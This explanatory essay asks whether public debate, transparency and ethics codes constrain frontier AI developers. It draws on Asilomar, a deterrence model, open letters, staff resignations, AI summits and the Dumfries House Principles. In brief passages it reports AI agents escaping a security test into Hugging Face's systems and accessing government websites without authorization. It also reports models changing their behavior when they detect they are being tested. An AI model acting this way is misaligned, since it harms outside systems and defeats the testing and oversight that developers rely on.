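# Open dialogue, transparent research and ethics frameworks as ways to keep AI beneficial

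## How debate, openness and ethics codes are supposed to influence AI developers

Many companies, governments and researchers recommend open dialogue, transparent research and ethics frameworks for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial. They expect that if people argue about AI in the open, developers publish what they learn and build, and everyone works from agreed principles, developers will make safer and fairer systems than they otherwise would. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

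The Partnership on AI, which a group of large technology companies launched in 2016, commits its members in its *Tenets* to "open research and dialogue" about what AI means for society, the economy, law and ethics. A much newer example is the Dumfries House Principles on AI, for which King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace on December 4, 2026. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop the principles, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British organization that hosts policy discussions, wants them to frame the values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

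Public dialogue here means any exchange in which people outside a company can question or press the people inside it, including open letters, citizens' assemblies, government summits and meetings between rival companies. Some of these exchanges are only partly public. The Dumfries House participants, for example, worked out their text in confidential discussions and then published it.

Transparency covers published research and company disclosure. Published research lets other scientists learn how a method works or where it fails. A developer can go further and release open weights, meaning a model's trained parameters, so that others can run, study and alter the model. Company disclosure gives outsiders information about a particular product or the company's own conduct, usually in a system card or model card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, tests, risks and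 limits. Independent evaluation, in which people from outside the company test or review a model or the company itself, can provide the same kind of facts without relying on the company's own account.

An ethics framework usually starts from an ethics code, a written set of principles for the conduct of a profession, company or industry. Codes tend to be general, while a voluntary commitment is a narrower public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Some developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

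### Where the idea comes from

The precedent people cite most often comes from biology. On February 24, 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Most were American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). Biologists had already called a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed at the meeting that researchers should design containment into their experiments and match its strength to the estimated risk.

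The outcome of this discussion matters for the argument about AI. It led to guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that every institution taking NIH money has to follow. Private companies that took none followed them too. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the episode "a remarkable success story", but acknowledge that critics have long asked whether the right people took part.

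The scientists acted partly because they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", in the words of the biochemist Paul Berg, an organizer of the meeting, quoted in *Trust in Science*. So the founding case of open self-restraint was in part an attempt to prevent a wider debate. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the work on cancer.

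The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference at Asilomar and have gathered 5,720 signatures. The 23 principles include a healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers, a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency", and cooperation between development teams to avoid cutting corners on safety, but none sets a penalty for a breach.

By then OpenAI had made openness a founding promise. OpenAI (2015) announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. It was a non-profit, and its founders reasoned that without financial obligations it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In 2018 OpenAI cut a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its mission statement, as Willison found by comparing successive versions.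 In its Charter of the same year, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. That may have been sincere, since some findings are dangerous to spread, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a paper for safety reasons or commercial ones.

### Informing developers and constraining them

A developer that changes course after a debate or a publication may have learned something or come under pressure, and it is useful to distinguish the two. An information effect occurs when a practice helps people who already want a good outcome by giving them knowledge they lacked. A constraint occurs when a practice leads a developer to give up money, time or advantage.

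The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a study that illustrates the information effect. Researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A company that wanted a chatbot to be both kind and accurate could easily have missed this problem, but it has good reason to use the finding once it is public.

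Knowing about a risk does less to change a developer's behavior when the developer gains by taking the risk anyway. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why this can happen. The first is that many of the harms fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to fake intimate images of another person, the victim need not be a customer of anyone involved. The second is competition, since a firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Even a well-meaning manager who would like two more months of testing may reasonably suspect that the only result would be the same customers using a rival's model.

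In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company that kept this promise would give up most of what it competes for, so good information alone is unlikely to ensure that it does.

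### When a self-interested company keeps a costly promise

The economics of law enforcement offers a simple way to think about constraint. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), assumed that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from the other uses of their time and resources. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

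where Y is the income from the offense, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average sum of money, this reduces to Y − p × f.

Now apply it to a company that is thinking of breaking a promise. What it gains is the cost it no longer has to bear. Call that cost C, the chance that someone detects the breach p, and the penalty that follows detection S. Breaking the promise brings in C and costs p × S on average, so a purely self-interested company keeps the promise only if

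C < p × S

In Becker's model, p is the chance of conviction, which requires more than detection. Courts usually don't enforce voluntary promises, and in that case the penalty, S, is whatever customers, staff, investors and governments choose to do once they know a promise was broken.

In an example with invented figures, a company has promised to hold each new model back for outside testing, and the delay costs it $200 million in sales. If it quietly skips the tests, there is a 30% chance that anyone finds out, and exposure would cost it $300 million in lost contracts. The expected penalty is 0.3 × $300 million, or $90 million, which is less than $200 million, so the company breaks its promise. If the chance of detection rises to 90%, the expected penalty becomes $270 million and the company keeps its promise. The expected penalty equals the cost of the delay when the chance of detection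 is two-thirds. At a 30% chance of detection, exposure would have to cost more than about $667 million for the company to keep its promise. And if the delay cost $400 million, no amount of transparency would be enough, because even certain exposure would cost only $300 million.

Each of the three practices affects a different part of this condition. A code defines what counts as a breach. The Dumfries House Principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, but Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that people could quote them back at the companies that endorsed them. Transparency raises p. There is plenty of room to raise it, because much of what developers know about safety problems during development and their models' results on internal tests stays inside the company. Public debate raises S by making customers, employees and legislators care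 about a breach when they hear of one.

Because p and S multiply, a high value of one has no effect if the other is zero. A company faces no penalty over a detailed system card that nobody reads. An angry public without facts cannot tell a company that skipped its tests from one that ran them, so it will probably punish both or neither. Without an ethics code, people who learn that a company tested a model for two weeks have no agreed standard for saying that was too short.

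Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, follows the scholar Mark Bovens in holding that accountability requires information about an agent's conduct, a competent body to which the agent must justify it, and the power to impose consequences. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and judged the voluntary commitments of frontier developers to have the weakest institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. Rost also notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior. An honest company may therefore publish test results that mislead its readers and itself, in which case more disclosure would do little to improve accountability.

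Dialogue between rivals can also lower C. If every competitor delays its models for the same tests, each loses fewer customers by waiting, and a promise that would have lost one company too much business on its own may become practical for all of them. The Asilomar principle against corner-cutting rests on this logic. Conversely, C rises as competition intensifies, and a company may then abandon a promise it once meant to keep, even though nobody has become less watchful or less critical.

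A company that wrote its own code can also rewrite it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief executive, does not mention stepping aside for a safer project, as Euronews (2026) noted. Altman instead promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, and says the company deserves an enormous amount of scrutiny. This transparency makes changes easier to see, but an announced revision is not a breach, and whether the company faces any consequences depends entirely on how outsiders react.

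The condition C < p × S describes a company that cares only about money, but real companies contain people who also care about other things. Becker allowed for this with a catch-all variable, u, which includes a person's willingness to break the law. He noted that if people became more law-abiding, say through education, offenses would fall with no change in punishment. An ethics code might have the same effect on engineers who come to believe in it. Professional pride can also help, since a researcher may refuse to sign off on a safety test because it is sloppy. The private companies that followed the NIH guidelines without taking NIH money had no funding to lose, though some may have feared lawsuits or legislation that would cover them.

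The condition also depends on the company knowing what the right action is, and often nobody knows. Imperiale and Casadevall think the fears at Asilomar about dangerous new microbes were greatly overstated, and Altman now calls OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing the weights of its model GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". People who are unsure need evidence more than a threat, so the information effect becomes important again in these cases.

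### Whether the practices are enough

Some people hold that dialogue, transparency and ethics largely suffice. According to an editorial in The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, "dialogue and knowledge sharing are the best ways to strike the right balance". Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, argued on a panel summarized in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026) that ethical AI systems are more trustworthy and more widely adopted. In the terms above, this means that C is small or even negative, because good conduct helps sell the product. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, but much less so for harms to people who never bought the product. Few people seem to favor relying on dialogue, transparency and ethics alone, and the same editorial speaks well of a new Emirati law to protect children online.

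A larger group thinks the practices help only when backed by enforcement. A commentary from the World Council of Churches criticizes a UN scientific panel for calling transparency and accountability key pillars of access to justice while identifying no mechanisms for either. Developers have also taken this position, at least in their public statements. OpenAI (2026) supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasize transparency, protection for whistleblowers and "enforceable accountability". It also wants a federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks, so how much constraint it is asking for depends on how strict the federal rules are. The Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the Asilomar principles, has gone further than either and in 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific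 consensus that it is safe.

Others believe these practices do harm by delaying laws. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, argued in 2019 that industry cultivates ethical debates to put off regulation. Critics call this ethics washing, which means using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible or delay regulation without changing conduct. Berg's remark about Asilomar shows that even scientists who care about safety can want to head off restrictions.

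The delay is harder to establish, because one has to show that a worthwhile law would otherwise have come sooner. Dialogue can also bring law closer. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) reported that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who helped found the Partnership on AI, said at its launch that its research might guide regulators to the places where AI needs regulation. If the critics are right, though, a code can weaken the constraint it seems to offer. The public learns from it what would count as a breach, but legislators conclude from it that they need not set a fine for one, which keeps S low.

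## Open letters, staff dissent and other public pressure

Public criticism does an AI company little harm until someone who hears it withholds something the company needs. Customers can buy elsewhere, skilled staff can leave or decline to join, and investors can refuse to buy shares. Legislators can take away the company's freedom to decide for itself. In the condition C < p × S, these people determine S, the penalty for a broken promise. They can also punish conduct that no promise covered.

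### Who can make criticism costly

Staff usually know the most about what goes wrong inside a company, but they also take the greatest risk by talking about it. Outside scientists can speak more freely but mostly have to rely on what the company publishes.

Customers are a weak check on a company when demand exceeds what it can supply, because it has little reason to fear that a few will leave in protest. In September 2026, days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn worldwide attention, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

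Investors may push in the opposite direction. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, and some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster, according to *Slamming on the Brakes* (Liu, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic told prospective investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). An investor who took that warning seriously might well have wanted the company to say less about safety.

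Staff have more leverage, at least when they act together, as Google employees did when they protested over military work. Someone who resigns alone can do much less. Anthropic, for instance, has more than 5,000 employees and can carry on without any one researcher.

Legislators have the most useful power, because a law can bind every competitor at once. But legislators are slow, and AI companies lobby them over what the law should require.

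Criticism can fail at several points. Managers may dismiss a warning that nobody outside the company hears. Even when a warning becomes public, customers who agree with it may keep buying the product because they like it, and employees who agree may stay because they think the company's rivals are worse.

### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed.

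No major developer announced such a pause. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company within months. Asking companies to act together made sense given the competition, but it also gave each one a reason to wait for the others. Legislators were more receptive. That April, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act said they shared some of the letter's concerns and called for an international summit on powerful AI.

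In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but it set no deadline and named no company. Realistically, only governments could have imposed the prohibition, since it would have to cover developers who disagreed with it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up the goal of developing superintelligence, and a year later a departing researcher still described both as racing toward it.

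The third letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, targeted a single company. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released it on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories said that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The center also complained that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, according to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*.

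The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI. This breadth made the statement newsworthy but also hard to satisfy. If Anthropic slowed down, that might please the safety researchers but would do nothing for signatories who mainly object to regulation that they think serves Anthropic's interests. Some of them also run AI companies and could gain if Anthropic lost standing.

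Anthropic's share sale went ahead the next day and raised a record $81 billion-plus at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but closer to $1 trillion by November 28. The statement probably did not cause the fall, since it was already public when investors bid the price up.

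When Nolan asked about the company's culture, an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. The spokesperson was not responding directly to the statement, and defended the company's strategy without answering the more specific charge that Anthropic had weakened its promises while continuing to advertise its caution.

Of the three requests, the 2023 one was the easiest to check, because it gave a length of time and a threshold. The 2026 statement asked the public to "reject" Anthropic's conduct without saying what a customer or an investor should do, or what Anthropic could change to have the judgment withdrawn. Even a company that wanted to compromise would have had trouble working out what to offer. The statement may still have discouraged some recruits or strengthened the case for a law.

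### From the Hugging Face incident to a call for resignations

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work on new models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

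During the slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold even after some other work resumed. It also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, which it estimated took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Liu reported that some people online asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check its account, since a company whose training run had gone badly might also call the delay a safety pause.

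This first slowdown came three weeks before the autumn's first widely read resignation, so the resignation can't have caused it. The incident is the obvious cause, though publicity around it may have added to the pressure. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's own review, released later in August, showed the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

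On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also complained that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

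The post had 104 million views within about a day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

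Company leaders soon began discussing a slowdown. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said developers might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release.

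Siddiqui links Altman's remarks to the resignations, the viral warnings and the disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments. That is plausible, and pressure may well have affected when other leaders spoke, but it is much harder to show that the pressure changed what they wanted. Amodei's essay, for example, elaborated on a policy framework that Anthropic had already published, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

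Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a joint standards body to test advanced models. Rubio-Licht (2026) noted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that those talks had started before the September uproar, after Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed such a body in July. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would require developers to admit outside evaluators, became public a week after Coxon resigned, but only the timing connects the two events. Supporting a bill also requires little of a company unless the bill passes, so it is weaker evidence of constraint than stopping a training run.

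In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time on its most advanced models, just after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on September 28 the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorized behavior.

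This decision has the clearest link to dissent of any that autumn, but the dissent was internal. Public pressure may have helped the researchers get their way. OpenAI also had some reason to want to look careful, because the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, where companies signed a voluntary pledge.

The next day The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to Yang's *OpenAI Was Warned Before Its AI Went out of Control* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report, the employees said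 OpenAI added no security measures. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

OpenAI's managers dismissed one staff warning and acted on a later one. The warnings concerned different things, and the second may simply have been more convincing. But the break-in had also happened between the two warnings. After it, executives could no longer treat an escape as hypothetical, and they knew journalists and legislators would ask about the next escape.

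A company that ignores an internal warning can also lose money over it later. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of OpenAI, argued that the newspaper's headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued the company over harm from its agents. He also called for new management. Emails like these can help a plaintiff show that executives knew of a danger and went ahead, which would raise S even if no customers left.

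David Robinson's resignation followed on October 3. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

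OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson, who had already acknowledged that the company improves its safeguards after each failure but thought that was too late.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, urged safety-minded staff to quit in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Later that month OpenAI named "pacing the frontier" as one of its policy aims. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers and for government measures to change their incentives, but said concrete proposals on pacing would come "soon".

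### Whether public opinion has moved companies or legislators

Polls suggest that many Americans share the critics' unease. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults along with its statement on superintelligence. In that poll, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, and 5% favored fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on this question, so its wording deserves some caution, but the AP-NORC survey found similar unease.

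These opinions don't seem to have lost the companies many customers. In the AP-NORC survey, 21% of adults said they had used, or planned to use, AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterm elections. People can consistently use a chatbot and wish its maker would slow down, because cancelling one subscription means giving up a useful product without changing the pace of development.

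Companies that face the same public have also moved in different directions, which suggests that strategy and belief shape their policies more than public opinion does. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the positions of five developers and found that their most important disagreement was over whether to slow down at all. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a dangerous model. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and OpenAI has not settled whether the government's testers should be able to stop a release. Meta rejects review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month.

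Legislators have more reason to respond, because the people who answer polls also vote. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and the members of the European Parliament who answered the 2023 letter were already writing a law. But the effect of opinion is hard to separate from that of the incidents, which alarmed voters and legislators at the same time. Rubio-Licht, however, describes the Trump administration as unconvinced that AI poses the kind of risks the industry is warning about. On this evidence, public opinion has done more to get bills written than to change what companies build, though bills don't bind anyone until they become law.

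### Whether worried staff should leave

The case for staying is that a company listens to the people it depends on. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected, and probably no one would have objected if they had all resigned in August. If the most worried employees leave first, managers will also hear fewer objections each year, and people who are comfortable with the current pace will write the safety tests.

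The first argument for leaving is that objecting from inside may not work, as with the two OpenAI employees whose emails changed nothing. Someone who stays also gives the company skill and a reputation for taking safety seriously, which help it recruit and raise money. Leaving can also inform the public, and a resignation is more believable than a signature on a letter because the person gives up more. Coxon left the industry altogether, so the warning is hard to dismiss as a bid for a better job at a rival.

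Coxon's resignation mostly gave the public a judgment about risks that both companies had already acknowledged, and the post's reach mattered more than any new fact in it. Robinson, by contrast, knew how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, and outsiders who rely on those reports had good reason to want that knowledge. But with Robinson gone, the next report will lack an author who was willing to say that the company was moving too fast.

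Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and told the public much the same thing as Coxon. This is the best option when possible, since the company keeps a critic and the public still hears the criticism. But it depends on the employer's tolerance and on whether the employee can give an opinion without disclosing secrets. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information shortly before Robinson left, though no report connected the dismissals to Robinson's departure. Justified or not, the dismissals may have convinced colleagues that it was safer to keep quiet. Whistleblower laws protect only some of what they might want to say.

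Bengio's advice makes most sense as a call for collective action. A single resignation mainly makes news, but if a large share of the people who can train frontier models left within a few months, the companies would have to slow down whether or not they agreed with the critics. Researchers face the same difficulty as companies considering a pause, because each one who leaves immediately gives up influence and income but does little to slow development unless many others leave too.

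## Convened dialogue among companies, governments and citizens

A company that would slow down if its rivals did the same might find out in a meeting whether they would, which it couldn't learn from a public protest. Since 2023, governments, foundations and the British King have brought AI leaders together to seek terms they could all accept. Companies have also asked ordinary people how AI should behave. Both kinds of dialogue depend heavily on who chooses the question and whether anyone has to act on the answer.

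### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose its subject, the risks of frontier AI. Twenty-eight nations, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on cooperating to reduce those risks, according to Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit*. The declaration did not require anything of developers. At the summit, Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced one of its own. World leaders also asked for a scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks, which became the International AI Safety Report.

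At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to have their testing institutes work together. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment and access. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in a developing economy (Keating, 2026, *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*). More than 80 countries and international organizations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain, but it was again voluntary. As the summits grew, they spent less time on the few companies that build frontier models. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued that for poorer countries safety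 is closely tied to inclusion, and a government whose citizens have little access to AI has good reason to put access on the agenda.

The testing institutes and the scientific review have lasted longest. techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* records that the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, kept evaluating frontier models through 2025. The Bletchley summit may not deserve all the credit, since Britain had set up a task force for this work months earlier. These testers have a clear information effect because they can find a fault that a developer missed and report it before the model is released, but they cannot block the release if the developer disagrees.

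The review has similar limits. Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, and staff of the British institute helped run the review's secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The countries listed as having nominated members to the advisory panel include China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

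The review makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Agreeing on the facts helps governments make that choice, but they could accept every finding in the review and still disagree about how much risk to tolerate.

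### The Dumfries House Principles

On September 17, 2026, King Charles III hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported beforehand that about 30 people were expected, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The King, who by convention stays out of policy, intended to listen and encourage debate.

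King Charles asked whether the participants could agree on principles to champion together. The Ditchley Foundation then developed the text in confidential discussions it ran through the autumn, according to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. The foundation published the text on December 4.

The first of the ten principles describes AI as an essential engine of human progress, and the second calls prudence at the frontier common sense. Under the next three, AI must serve people and the environment, no one may hold unaccountable power over it, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The sixth applies the principles to the physical world as well as the digital one. The last four call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design; fair sharing of its benefits and burdens; more fulfilling work; and better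 education for young and disadvantaged people.

The practical implications attached to each principle are more demanding than the principles themselves, which few developers would object to. One of these implications, according to Thesis9, is that people should be able to appeal to a person whenever AI plays a part in the most important decisions about health, justice, education or security. Anyone can check whether a hospital or a court offers such an appeal. Checking whether a developer has been prudent is much harder, because two companies could both claim prudence even if one tests a model for a week and the other for a year.

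Sources differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, citing the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement named no signatories and referred instead to people who "contributed to the development of the Principles, including participants from" those companies and others. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, thanked attendees and contributors on behalf of The King's Foundation and did not mention signing. The organizers' own accounts are better evidence, so the safest description is that company representatives helped write the principles.

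The difference matters because it is hard to accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made. OpenAI has left itself a little more open to criticism than the others. George Osborne, who leads its work with national governments, welcomed the principles and said developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". If OpenAI rushes a model out next year, critics can quote him, whereas they have less to quote against a company whose staff took part and said nothing.

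Hassabis approved of Ditchley's decision not to prescribe a regulatory system. In remarks carried by The Straits Times, he praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by. On the same day, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), he said that safety and security research needed at least ten times the money and talent, and that the time left to get the science right was shrinking. A principle with a figure like that would have given outsiders something to measure.

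The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The principles do little to change that, because they are voluntary and the companies helped draft them.

### What the public loses when the talks are closed

Confidentiality is usually defended on the grounds that people speak more freely without an audience. An executive might privately admit that the company's safety tests are weak, or describe the conditions under which it would slow down. A public admission could quickly reach investors and opposing lawyers.

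The organizers of the September meeting published no agenda or guest list in advance and did not promise an account of what participants said. The King later acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the public doesn't know who disagreed or about what. If one company proposed a firm limit on frontier development and another refused, customers and staff could not reward the first or punish the second, and both companies would receive the same royal endorsement. This confidentiality keeps S, the penalty for bad conduct, close to zero.

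Closed talks also exclude people who might have corrected the participants, such as a nurse or teacher who could have described how an appeal to a human reviewer works when the reviewer has four minutes per case. The Next Web observed that because ministers were also invited, nobody outside the room can tell whether the companies were deliberating or lobbying.

Ditchley could have published the full list of participants, the successive drafts and an anonymized summary of the main disagreements, and kept most of the candor. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 let 16 journalists in and still reached an agreement.

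### The proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

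Burnham wants world leaders to ratify an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. The larger obstacle may be the United States. The Next Web reported that it had been asking the G20 not to create any mechanisms for governing AI. An agreement without American support would leave out the government with the most direct power over most frontier developers.

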